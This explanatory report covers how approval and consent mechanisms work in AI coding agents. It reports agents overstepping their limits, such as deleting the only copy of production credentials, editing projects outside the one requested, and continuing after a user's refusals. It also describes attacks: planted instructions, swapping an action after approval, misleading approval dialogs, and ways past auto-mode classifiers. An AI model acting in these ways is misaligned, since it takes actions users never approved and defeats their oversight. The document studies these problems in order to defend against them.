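| Part | What the user approved | When the approval no longer applies |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The owner of the computer said yes | The answer comes from someone else or from the agent |
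| Action | Installing a package | The agent wants to run a separate script |
| Target | The project folder | The package would go into a folder that all projects share |
| Data | One named package, in one version | The version changes, or the step would send a file elsewhere |
| Information | The prompt showed the package's name and source | The name or source shown was false |
| Duration | Until the installation ends | The user has moved on to another task |
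| Number of uses | Once | The agent has already installed the package |

An action outside these limits may be harmless, but the user has not made a decision about it, so the runtime should ask again.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes treating an approval as the right to carry out one action once. The right lapses if the target, the amount or another relevant circumstance changes. For example, if someone approves the payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the supplier, the approval no longer authorizes the payment, even though the invoice is the same. This is sensible, because the person would probably have refused if they had known about the block. But it is hard to decide in advance which circumstances matter, since a supplier's new phone number should not cancel a payment. In the paper's tests of approvals, the researchers specified each task's requirements by hand.

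An action can also change while its name stays the same. *Matoi* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support operation that issues a refund, retrieves a document and starts a notification. A configuration update could add a data export to it. Someone who approved the operation before the update did not approve the export.

Runtimes often do not record how long an approval lasts or how many times the agent can use it. An audit in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found five cases in which an approval worked only once during a normal run but worked again if someone restored the run to an earlier saved state.

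### Why approving one step does not approve the next

Suppose the installation guide tells the agent to install a database package and then run a setup script from the linked page. The agent asks before installing the package, and the user recognizes the name, checks the version and approves. When the agent reaches the script, it may treat it as already approved, because the user agreed to set up the database and the script is part of that job. But the user has seen only the package's name and version, and may not know that the script or the page it came from exists.

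The wording of the prompt can make this mistake more likely. A request to "continue with the database setup" literally covers both steps but doesn't describe either. A prompt that lists the package and the script, with the source of each, would let the user approve them together. This is a reasonable way to reduce the number of prompts, provided that the runtime requests approval again when the agent adds a step.

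The same applies if the installation fails and an error message recommends another package. Installing that package is a new action with a new target, even though the recommendation came from software the user approved.

It can also be unclear how much a refusal covers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee had refused several requests from Codex, which eventually stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a user might forbid an agent to read a password file, or forbid anything that requires the password. If the user forbids only reading the file, the agent could still finish the task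 in another way that requires the password.

### Standing approvals

Standing approvals save time, but the user has to judge actions that nobody has proposed yet.

Trusting a folder is an especially broad approval because it covers files that may not exist yet. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, coding agents ask for this trust only the first time a user opens the folder, although files that start programs or expand the agent's permissions can change later. Anthropic explains that Claude Code handles one of these risks with a separate approval prompt for a project's tool servers, which are programs that give the agent extra tools. Asking again after every change would be impractical, since the agent edits files in the folder as part of its work. Asking only after changes to files that can start programs or grant permissions would be more practical.

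Claude Code also lets users stop it from asking about a particular command. If a user does this for a project's test command, the saved rule covers later sessions anywhere in the same repository, according to Anthropic. It also covers versions of the command with extra text at the end. An approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends. Because the project's own files determine what the test command runs, its effects can change while the saved rule still matches.

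In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how eight coding agents store approvals. Four of them turn a user's approval into a rule that can allow later actions. To measure how quickly these rules accumulate, the researchers saved the approvals from a series of ordinary tasks. They then tested new actions that would normally require a prompt and counted how many the saved rules allowed.

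| Agent | What a later action must match | New actions allowed after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The name of the tool | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | The name of the program | 84% |
| Codex | The beginning of the command | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command, in the same project | 11% |

Goose reached 100% after a single task. In Gemini CLI, approving a change to one text file's access settings can create a rule that lets the same program change other files' settings. The new actions were ordinary ones, and users create standing approvals to avoid such prompts, so these percentages are not failure rates. But a rule that matches only a name would also allow a harmful action.

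Codex's rules are much narrower. However, Zhang and colleagues found that a rule records the beginning of the command but not the task, the project or the reason for the approval. The rule therefore remains valid in other projects, including ones the user has just downloaded from a stranger.

In controlled tests with approvals from 64 earlier tasks, attacks on the four most susceptible models succeeded 11% to 35% of the time when each approval covered a whole tool, 1% to 4% when it covered an exact resource, and never when it expired with the task. The last result follows from the design of the test, since the attacker's actions were never part of the user's current task. Expiry also means users have to approve the same routine commands again in the next task. Zhang and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the runtime keeps the approval, records the circumstances that made the action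 acceptable, and prompts the user again if they change.

Some systems try to learn a user's preferences from past approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as proof of what the user wants. About a third of the practitioners who answered their questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time. If a runtime turned repeated approvals into standing permissions, an action that a user approved out of fatigue in one session could stay approved in later ones.

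Users can also write standing rules themselves. In Yan's study, the rules concerned everyday consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, rather than commands. Most people understand these consequences better than shell commands, but the runtime then has to work out which of them a command will have. This can be difficult when the command runs a script.

### A configuration that stayed approved after it changed

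A flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, came from tying an approval to a name. Cursor can start outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. A configuration file in the project specifies the command that starts each tool, and Cursor asked the user to approve a configuration the first time it appeared.

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, reported that Cursor linked this approval to the configuration's name and did not check whether the contents had changed, so a different command could run under the old approval. Debian's *CVE-2025-54136* lists the flaw as present in versions up to 1.2.4 and fixed in version 1.3. Cursor released version 1.3 in July 2025, less than two weeks after receiving the report. According to Charikov and colleagues, any change to a configuration, even an added space, now triggers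 a new prompt.

This rule sometimes requires approval for harmless changes, but it is a good trade-off for a file that can start programs and usually changes much less often than source code. It does not detect changes to the program that a configuration starts if the configuration itself stays the same.

### The dispute over GhostApproval

In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* disclosed that approval dialogs in several coding tools named a different file from the one the tool would change. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, had reported the problem to six vendors earlier in the year, and the vendors disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability.

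Anthropic at first replied that the case was outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is designed to resist. The user had confirmed that they trusted the folder when starting Claude Code there, and had then approved the edit. Wiz replied that informed consent requires accurate information, so a user who sees the wrong file name cannot make a meaningful security decision.

Anthropic's argument has some merit. An agent needs considerable freedom to work in a folder, and no product can remove every risk once a user has said they trust a malicious folder. The trust dialog would also serve little purpose if the user's answer had no consequences.

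However, the argument does not show that the user approved the edit. Wiz's case involved files outside the trusted folder, and the user had agreed to change a different file. The user may have been careless to trust a stranger's project, but doing so did not mean consenting to every later change. The runtime can also prevent the mistake more easily, because it can look up the file's real location before showing the dialog, while the user would have to investigate a file name that doesn't look suspicious.

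Amazon, Cursor and Google treated the problem as a vulnerability and fixed it. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the reports but then stopped responding without releasing a fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*. Wiz is not neutral, because Google makes one of the affected tools and competes with Anthropic, but the fixes by Amazon and Cursor support its view that the problem was real.

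Wiz noted that current versions of Claude Code also warn users before writing to sensitive files. On July 7, Anthropic told Wiz that an internal review had led it to release its warning on February 5, nine days before Wiz submitted the report. It also said that an earlier refusal to comment had been an automatic reply.

If so, Wiz's report did not prompt the warning. But the two accounts do not fully agree, because Anthropic says the warning arrived in version 2.1.32, while Wiz appears to list a later version, 2.1.42, as affected. The original warning may not have covered every case Wiz tested.

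### Stating the scope in the request

An agent can do more than the user wanted even when no attacker is involved and every dialog is accurate. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which it had permission to edit.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such actions overeager in *Overeager Coding Agents*. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some production credentials. Three of the four agents they tested deleted the credentials.

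*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) measures overeagerness against the "effective mandate", which is what a reasonable user would understand they had authorized. By that standard, deleting the credentials went too far, though reasonable users might disagree about whether tidying includes deleting old drafts.

Qu and colleagues tested whether stating what the user consented to would reduce overeager actions. They wrote two versions of each of 76 harmless tasks, identical except that only one included this statement. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three different models and approval prompts turned off. The table shows how often Claude Code took at least one overeager action.

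| Model | With the statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The effect was much smaller in their main benchmark of 500 scenarios, which also varied features such as the wording of the request and the number of distracting files. GLM-4.6's rate was 14.4% when the request gave no limits and 11.8% when it explicitly marked things as out of scope. The difference for MiniMax-M2.7 was 3.1 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. Qu and colleagues describe the larger effect as an upper bound for tasks that are especially sensitive to the statement. Results from the smaller set were also unstable. Without the statement, MiniMax-M2.7's rate was 21.1% in one version of the test and 6.6% in another.

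The choice of agent made a larger difference in the main benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenHands being more likely to ask before continuing. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up that adapts its scenarios to provoke overeager behavior, found it in 19.5% of tasks. Both benchmarks use scenarios designed to elicit this behavior, so their rates don't measure how common it is in ordinary use.

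*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for stating the scope. The researchers tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. When requests named their target directly, the agents proposed out-of-scope actions for at most 3% of them. When requests identified the targets by a range of ticket numbers, the agents did so for 34% to 63%, depending on the agent.

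The researchers then added a statement of the permitted environment, owner and component to every request. A cleanup request might, for example, allow deletion only of development files that belonged to one user and one part of the software. None of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 reruns. They also did the work better:

| Agent | Correct final result, original request | Correct final result, scope stated |
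|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 25% | 94% |
| Codex | 34% | 99% |
| Qwen Code | 21% | 49% |

In the original runs, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the agent's tool results. The agents were therefore mostly guessing at limits they had not been given, rather than ignoring limits they knew. A careful agent could still have asked before deleting someone else's files.

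Yang and colleagues derived their statements of scope from the benchmark's answers, so no relevant limit was missing. Users may do worse in practice, because they may forget a limit or not know that they need one. The benchmark's original requests were also deliberately ambiguous. All the out-of-scope actions came from harmless requests, so the results do not show how well a stated scope would withstand an attacker.

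When an agent follows an installation guide, the user could tell it to install only the packages listed on the project's own page, change only files in the project folder, and ask before sending anything elsewhere. These limits would not stop the agent from installing a malicious package already on the project's list.

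## Checking that the approved action is the one that runs

Even a narrow approval fails if the prompt describes one action and the agent runs another. In some approval prompts, the agent writes the description, so a planted instruction that misleads the agent can also mislead the user. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, uses the term "consent integrity" for the property that the user sees the real action and only that action runs under their approval.

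Weng was responding to an attack that the security company Checkmarx disclosed in 2025. In that attack, a compromised agent showed a harmless description while a different action ran. The vendors considered the attack outside their threat models, as Anthropic at first did with GhostApproval.

### "What you see is what you sign"

Digital signatures raised the same problem much earlier. A computer calculates a signature from a file's bits, but the person signing sees only what a program displays. According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, the company's founder, Peter Landrock, and its technology chief, Torben Pedersen, coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in 1998. The phrase means that a signature should apply to what the signer read.

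In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the phrase "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) "intrinsically wrong", because a signer sees only one possible representation of the bits, not the bits themselves. For example, a contract with an automatic date field can show one date when someone signs it and another a week later, although the file and its signature have not changed.

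A strong signature algorithm doesn't help if the computer that displays the document is compromised. Josang and Alfayyadh point out in *Robust WYSIWYS* that this can make people liable for something they never agreed to, or release them from something they did agree to.

Banks and makers of hardware wallets, which are small devices for approving transactions, have users check transactions on a separate screen. A secure chip in the device sends the details directly to that screen, so malicious software on the computer can't alter what the user reads.

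Weng gives two reasons why agents are harder to protect. First, the agent under attack may be the component that writes the description, so a different component has to write it. Second, anyone can understand an amount and a payee, but people may not be able to tell what a shell command will do by reading it.

### The four conditions

Weng's definition has four conditions, each of which an installation could violate:

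| Condition | What it requires | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful description | A trusted component describes the action by examining the action itself | The agent describes a script as a routine package installation |
| Visible effects | The description includes effects that matter for security, such as contacting a server or reading passwords | The prompt names a script but omits that it contacts a server |
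| Protected dialog | The agent cannot draw, cover or answer the dialog | The agent approves its own request |
| Binding | No other action runs under the user's consent | The package version changes after the user approves |

The trusted component, which Weng calls a mediator, must be outside the agent's control and receive every consequential action before it runs. The approval dialog also needs protection from the agent. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) reports that text on web pages led browser agents to press consent buttons without any person seeing the screen.

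No mediator can work out every effect of every program, so Weng also defines a weaker version of the property. In this version, the mediator shows the dangerous effects it can detect. If it can't classify an action, it marks the action as uninspectable instead of presenting it as safe. The user may get an incomplete explanation, but the explanation should never make a dangerous action look safe.

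### Approving one package

Suppose the installation guide recommends a database package called sample-db, and the agent asks to install it in the project's "packages" folder. A runtime that acts as the mediator could handle the request in five steps:

1. It stops the request before anything runs and puts it in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and every default written out.
2. It resolves the real target. If "packages" is a link to a folder elsewhere on the disk, the runtime records that other folder.
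3. It displays the resulting record in a dialog that the agent cannot change. Any explanation from the agent appears separately, with a label that says the runtime has not verified it.
4. If the user approves, it stores a hash of the record, together with the user, the task and an expiry time.
5. Immediately before the installation, it calculates the hash again from the action that is about to run.

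The record might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | Install a package |
| Package | sample-db |
| Version | 2.1.0 |
| Source | The public package index |
| Target | /home/ana/project/packages |

Let a be this record and H a hash function like the one for pinning documents. When the user approves, the runtime stores

h = H(a).

When the agent tries to run an action a′, the runtime allows it only if

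H(a′) = h,

the user and task are the same, and the approval has not expired or already served its purpose.

If the version changes from 2.1.0 to 2.2.0, the hash no longer matches, so the runtime blocks the installation and has to ask the user about the new version. But if the agent only writes the folder's address differently, the standard form stays the same and the user doesn't need to answer again.

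The software must apply the standard form consistently. *Approve What, Exactly?* examined Microsoft's open-source approval design and found that three of five sample decimal numbers would produce a different hash in software written in another programming language. This error is inconvenient but not dangerous, because it would block a valid action rather than allow an invalid one.

A runtime can also execute its stored copy of the approved action and ignore whatever the agent sends afterward. *Approve What, Exactly?* recommends this. The paper's audit was able to measure binding in eight approval mechanisms from developer frameworks and protocols. Three fully bound the approval to the action, and one did so partly. In the other four, someone or something could change the action after approval, for example by editing the saved conversation. The audit did not test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

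In the same researchers' scripted tests, changing an action after approval always succeeded when the approval covered a whole run or session, and never succeeded when it covered the exact action. The design should guarantee this, so the result confirms that their software worked but provides little evidence of how common such attacks are.

### When a file changes but the command does not

Suppose the guide's next step runs a setup script. The command contains the script's name but not its contents, so the hash of the command stays the same if someone edits the script after the user approves the command.

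OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had this flaw until March 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-32921* (2026) describes how an attacker could get approval for a script, change it before it ran and execute the new contents under the old approval. According to an advisory published by GitLab, the first fix, on March 7, covered shell scripts and a few other kinds. A review the next day found two kinds the fix had missed, and the developers released another fix on March 9.

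The problem then reappeared in other programs that run scripts. As OSV's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* explains, OpenClaw recognized such programs from a fixed list and skipped the check for any program not on it. Since version 2026.3.11, OpenClaw refuses to run a script under an approval unless it can identify exactly one local file to tie to that approval. This default is safer because an unfamiliar program now leads to an inconvenient refusal instead of a skipped check.

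According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the agent now records the exact arguments and working folder for commands on a paired device and, where relevant, the environment settings and the program's location. OpenClaw rejects the run if the command, folder, agent or session changes after the request, and it refuses to run a script whose contents have changed. Its developers call the file check "intentionally best-effort", because they can't predict every way a program might load other code.

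For a script with contents f, the runtime could store

h = H(a, H(f)).

It would also have to run the same copy that it hashed, since otherwise someone could change the file between the check and the run. The hash does not cover anything else the script reads or downloads, just as a guide's hash does not cover the pages it links to.

In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how much an accurate record of a command can leave out. They compared 111 approval records with what happened when the actions ran. They sorted the effects into six broad kinds, including file changes and network use, and counted the records that omitted at least one kind that occurred.

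| Information used | All 111 records | 11 runs on real public projects |
|---|---|---|
| What the approval record stated | 40 | 10 |
| Also what the command generally implies | 17 | 2 |
| Also the project's scripts and configuration | 13 | 0 |

One of the real projects was Vite, a tool for building websites. The agent asked to install the project's packages, and the approved command also ran a script that wrote to the project folder. Anyone who knew that package installers usually write files could have predicted this. But for some connections to outside tools, the researchers had to read the project's configuration to see that the action would use the network.

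In all 40 incomplete records, the researchers could not fully connect the user's approval, the exact files present at that moment and the later effects, but these gaps are not attacks. Broad categories of effects also miss important differences, since writing a temporary file and overwriting a password file both count as file changes.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues also prove a limit on any reviewer who sees only the command. Suppose two projects use the same build command, but only one project's build script contacts a server. If the reviewer sees identical information for both, no rule lets them reliably approve one and refuse the other. The reviewer must either know what the scripts do or treat both projects as risky.

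The researchers then tried to predict effects from the project's files before execution. Adding these predictions to the approval records reduced missing effects from 10 to 3 in 17 runs. But the policy they tested required an additional approval in 17 of 18 cases. A stricter rule would have reduced that to 7 but missed two of the seven cases in which the command alone did not reveal an effect. Better information about scripts can therefore lead to more prompts unless the runtime also filters out effects that don't matter.

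### Weng's prototype and its list of trusted tools

Weng built a prototype in about 500 lines of Python. It examines commands and the local scripts they call, describes dangerous effects and ties each approval to a hash. It prompts the user if it finds a danger or can't classify the action. A list of trusted tools allows some actions to run without a prompt.

Weng tested the prototype on two public collections that other people compiled. GTFOBins documents ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, and tldr-pages contains examples of their normal use. The table's figures for dangers among normal commands and for percentages of abuses were calculated from Weng's totals.

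| Prototype's response | 1,330 documented abuses | 28,798 normal commands |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| Prompted because the action was uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Prompted for another reason, such as a detected danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |

All 133 abuses that passed silently used a tool on the trusted list. Most may have been fairly harmless by themselves, since 85 wrote to temporary folders and 8 were basic operations such as creating a folder. Another 19 wrote files inside the project that could do harm only if a later step used them. The remaining 21 used risky features of otherwise ordinary tools, such as text editors. These 21 matter disproportionately because an attacker can choose which weakness to use.

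If a text editor is on the trusted list, the user doesn't have to approve routine edits, but an attacker may be able to abuse the editor's other features without triggering an approval prompt. Removing the editor from the list would stop those silent abuses but also require approval for every ordinary use. With an empty list, the user would have to approve everything.

The prototype marked 83.4% of the normal commands as uninspectable solely because their tool was not on the list. Better analysis can help somewhat. When Weng added checks for writes outside the project and broadened the detection of password access, the share of abuses that passed silently fell from 15.0% to 10.0%. Weng argues that a mediator that examines only commands can adjust this trade-off but can't eliminate it. Monitoring programs as they run might help, but the prototype doesn't do this.

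The "uninspectable" label was also more common on normal commands than on abuses, so it gives the user little reason to suspect an attack. About nine in ten prompts for normal commands had this label, so approval fatigue would probably lead users to ignore it. A prompt that names a specific danger is much more informative, but fewer than a third of the abuses produced one.

The 87.0% figure is not an estimate of how many prompts a programmer would see in a day, because the normal examples came from 6,503 tools, many of which most people never use. Coding agents probably run a few common tools much more often, and a list suited to those tools could greatly reduce prompts. Weng did not test the prototype with commercial agents, so its effect on real work is unknown.

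Weng also wrote 22 malicious test cases with forged or obscured actions. A comparison system that relied on the agent's description approved all of them. The prototype identified the danger in 17 and marked the other 5 as uninspectable. It also blocked all three attempts to substitute a different action after approval. These results are weaker evidence than the GTFOBins test because Weng wrote both the prototype and the cases. An earlier version scored perfectly on Weng's own cases but let common abuses pass.

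### What Weng assumed and did not test

The prototype did not establish the whole of consent integrity:

| Condition | What Weng built | What Weng assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful description | Software that describes an action it receives | The agent cannot avoid sending an action to it |
| Visible effects | An incomplete analyzer | No complete analyzer exists |
| Protected dialog | Nothing | The agent cannot alter or answer the dialog |
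| Binding | A hash check before execution | The agent cannot run an action without the check |

The assumption that the mediator sees every action is especially important, because an accurate dialog and a correct hash check do not protect against a program that the agent starts by another route. Weng suggests using the operating system's sandbox to ensure that the mediator sees every action. The sandbox would have to cover files, network connections and outside tools as well as the shell.

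Weng did not test whether people understand the descriptions. The owner of a hardware wallet can still approve a payment to a criminal even when the wallet displays that payment accurately.

Hossain and colleagues tested how well people understood approval prompts. Accuracy rose from 57.1% with a short description to 81.7% with one that explained the action's consequences. The study assumed that the displayed information was correct, but in a separate test, their monitoring software detected only 89.2% of 120 violations. Users can't respond to a danger that the software misses, even if the prompt explains everything else well.

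### Approvals recorded outside the model

*Approve What, Exactly?* proposes a two-part test for whether an approval protects an action. A compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must be bound to the exact action that runs. European rules for online payments have a similar requirement. The payer's authentication code must be linked to the amount and payee, the payer must see both, and changing either must invalidate the code.

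Several designs for agents meet part or all of this test:

| Design | Who describes the action | What the approval produces |
|---|---|---|
| Signed payment mandates | A trusted screen outside the agent | A signature tied to a particular checkout |
| Detailed authorization request on another device | The service that asks for permission | An access token |
| Phone passkey with a separate gateway | The gateway | A signature tied to the exact action |
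| Form in the Model Context Protocol | The tool server | An answer with no fixed link to an action |

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two signed mandates for purchases by AI agents. One shows the merchant that the agent may buy the items, and the other shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. The merchant signs the checkout details, and both mandates contain a hash of them. If the price or the items change, the hash no longer matches.

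In AP2, the user sees the purchase on a "Trusted Surface" before signing. This surface must run ordinary verified code and cannot delegate any of its work to a language model. Users can also sign limits in advance and let the agent complete a purchase later with its own key, in which case they never see the final purchase. AP2 recommends that these advance permissions expire as soon as the task allows.

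In the tests for *Approve What, Exactly?*, AP2 rejected every attempt to substitute a different payment. But its sample screen displayed a name chosen by the merchant, while the signature covered the merchant's identifier, so two payees could look the same to the user. AP2 also didn't enforce spending limits across several purchases unless the developer kept a running total.

A purchase is easier to describe than an installation, because the buyer mostly needs to know the items, price and payee. An equivalent record for a setup script would have to include the script's effects on files and the network, which raises the same problems that Weng and Zhang, Xia and colleagues found.

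Ordinary access tokens, which software presents to prove it has permission, can be much too broad. IETF's *Who authorizes the request* gives the example of a token that lets its holder make payments. The token shows that the holder may make payments in general, but not that anyone approved a particular $5,000 refund.

Rich Authorization Requests, an internet standard, lets an authorization request list the details of the action. A service can combine it with another standard, CIBA, to ask for approval on a separate device. According to *Approve What, Exactly?*, companies already offer this combination for agents. But the requesting service supplies the details, so a user who approves on a phone still depends on it to describe the action correctly. The approval also produces a token that any holder can use, not the user's signature on those details.

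*Approve What, Exactly?* presents a stronger design, built for its tests. A gateway on a separate computer describes the exact action and sends that description to the user's phone. The phone signs the action's hash with a passkey, a secret key that never leaves the device. The gateway then runs the action it stored, so the agent can't substitute another one.

In the experiments, the phone itself added no measurable protection. An equally trustworthy dialog on the agent's own computer gave the same results in 137 of 140 combinations of attack scenario and simulated user. The other three differed because only the phone version offered to allow similar actions later. No experiment compromised the computer's display, which is the situation where a second device would help most. The phone's signature can also prove the approval to someone else later.

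Who wrote the description made a much larger difference. When the agent lied about its actions, 54% of attacks succeeded if the simulated user saw only the agent's account, compared with 3% if the user carefully checked the gateway's description. The rate was again 54% if the user trusted the agent's explanation, which appeared beside the gateway's description. These simulations show how the design depends on the reader's behavior, but they don't show how real people would behave.

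A passkey also does not solve the old problem that Lioy and colleagues identified. The phone's secure component signs the hash without displaying what it represents, so the user has to trust that the description on a web page matches. An agent can also send too many requests to a phone. Even with limits on the number of prompts, repeated requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against one of the simulated users.

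Agent protocols differ in how closely they tie a user's answer to an action. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool server ask the user a question through a form. In one test, payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts produced identical forms, and both went through after the user accepted. The protocol's rules direct sensitive requests to a separate web page, so this weakness applies to the form and not to every approval made with the protocol.

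Microsoft's design ties each approval to a hash of the whole action, lets the approval be used only once, and does not accept a language model's answer as human approval. It resisted attempts to change the action after approval, but it let an agent open 50 approval requests at once because Microsoft leaves limits on their number to the surrounding software.

IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) proposes a signed receipt that outsiders could check without relying on the agent or the company that runs it. None of the runtimes in the *Approve What, Exactly?* audit produced such a record. A receipt could settle a dispute about which action the user approved, but not about whether the user understood the risk.

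## Automated reviewers in place of human approval

In Claude Code, a second model now usually decides whether to approve an action. This model stopped far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's comparison, but its performance depends heavily on what it has to judge. In early tests, Claude Code's auto mode let through 5.7% of simulated attempts to steal data and 81% of unauthorized actions when the user's request was ambiguous.

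### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode has one layer of protection for the text an agent reads and another for the actions it takes. For the text, a detector on Anthropic's servers scans what tools return, such as a web page or a command's output, before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the detector passes it on with a warning to treat it with suspicion and keep to the user's request. The warning is less useful for an installation guide, because the user asked the agent to follow it.

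The second layer puts each action through a fixed series of checks. In Anthropic's current documentation, the main steps are:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow an action, block it or require an approval prompt. Claude Code sets aside any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command.
2. Reads and most file edits in the working folder go ahead without review.
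3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and network requests that no rule has settled.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to continue.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage receives the same information and reasons about it before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage and skip the second, which saves time and money. However, the second stage can only clear false alarms and can't catch anything the first stage missed.

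Anthropic's first report listed more than twenty default rules for what to block, covering actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust unknown sources or bypass review. The classifier checks each action against these rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and then considers whether the user authorized it. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

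If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Claude Code originally ended unattended runs at this limit, since no user was there to approve the action. Now it refuses the action but lets the agent keep working, so a compromised agent can keep trying other approaches.

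### What the classifier cannot know

In the original design, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they could not mislead the classifier, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something. It also removed tool results, including the text of documents, because planted instructions usually appear there. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier never receives the file, but it can still block the transfer because the user did not ask for it.

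When Anthropic added the explanations and tool results, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

The drawback of this design is that the classifier gets little information about an instruction chain. When the agent in the installation example asks to install a database package, the classifier has the user's request to follow the guide and the installation command. It cannot tell whether the agent took the package's name from the guide or the linked page, or made it up. Anthropic acknowledges this problem with the example of a job number that the user never mentioned, and accepts it in exchange for resistance to injected text.

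Scripts create a similar gap. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the contents are in an earlier tool call, and Anthropic instructs the classifier to examine them. But if the script came with the project, the classifier may have only its name.

A document can still influence the classifier through CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier now also receives that file's contents, which lets it apply the user's standing instructions. But a project can include its own CLAUDE.md, which a stranger may have written.

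The other route is delegation, because instructions that one agent passes to another can look like the user's own. Claude Code therefore checks the task before the second agent starts, reviews each of its actions, and examines the result. If this last check finds a problem, the first agent still receives the result, but with a warning.

### Anthropic's first results

Anthropic reported the classifier's false positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false negative rate, which is the share of dangerous actions it lets through.

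| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but roughly tripled the share of dangerous actions that got through. The value of that tradeoff depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, a classifier that blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones would block about 40 harmless actions and 8 dangerous ones, so about five out of six blocks would be mistakes.

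So many false alarms would soon tire a person, but here the agent usually only has to try again. The first stage alone would raise about 850 false alarms instead of 40, and agents would often reach the limit of three consecutive blocks.

The 17% figure represents about 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so it leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those might also be harder for a classifier to catch.

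An agent can also try more than once before the limit stops it. If three attempts were independent, at least one would get through about 43% of the time, but the classifier may well block all three for the same reason.

### Treating related consent as consent

The classifier's main error was to assume that the user had consented, usually based on something the user had said or approved. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request). The agent was about to force-push, which can overwrite the history of a shared copy of the project, but the user had not mentioned overwriting history. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one.

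Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found made the classifier worse overall. A classifier that interpreted consent more strictly would presumably block more actions that the user wanted, since people rarely spell out every step of a request.

An installation guide makes this mistake especially easy, because "Follow this guide" is related to every step in it.

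According to Anthropic, the current rules require much more specific consent to clear a block. The user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, so telling the agent "you can force-push" is not enough. An approval covers only one action unless the user makes clear that it should last. For some actions, including sending secrets outside the organization, the user cannot give approval in the conversation and has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

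These limits are sensible and resemble those of a narrow approval prompt, but a language model has to interpret the conversation to apply them, which is less exact than checking a hash. The classifier also rereads the user's prohibitions from the conversation each time, so an instruction such as "don't push" can be lost when the runtime shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

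### AmPermBench

The first independent test of auto mode produced much worse figures. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026), Ji, Li and colleagues tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each asked the agent to cancel jobs, delete stored files, restart services or remove branches. For example, a user might ask it to cancel "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers when other people's jobs had similar names.

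Across these tasks, the agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. The researchers compared each with a list of the targets the user was supposed to have authorized.

| Actions | Unauthorized actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
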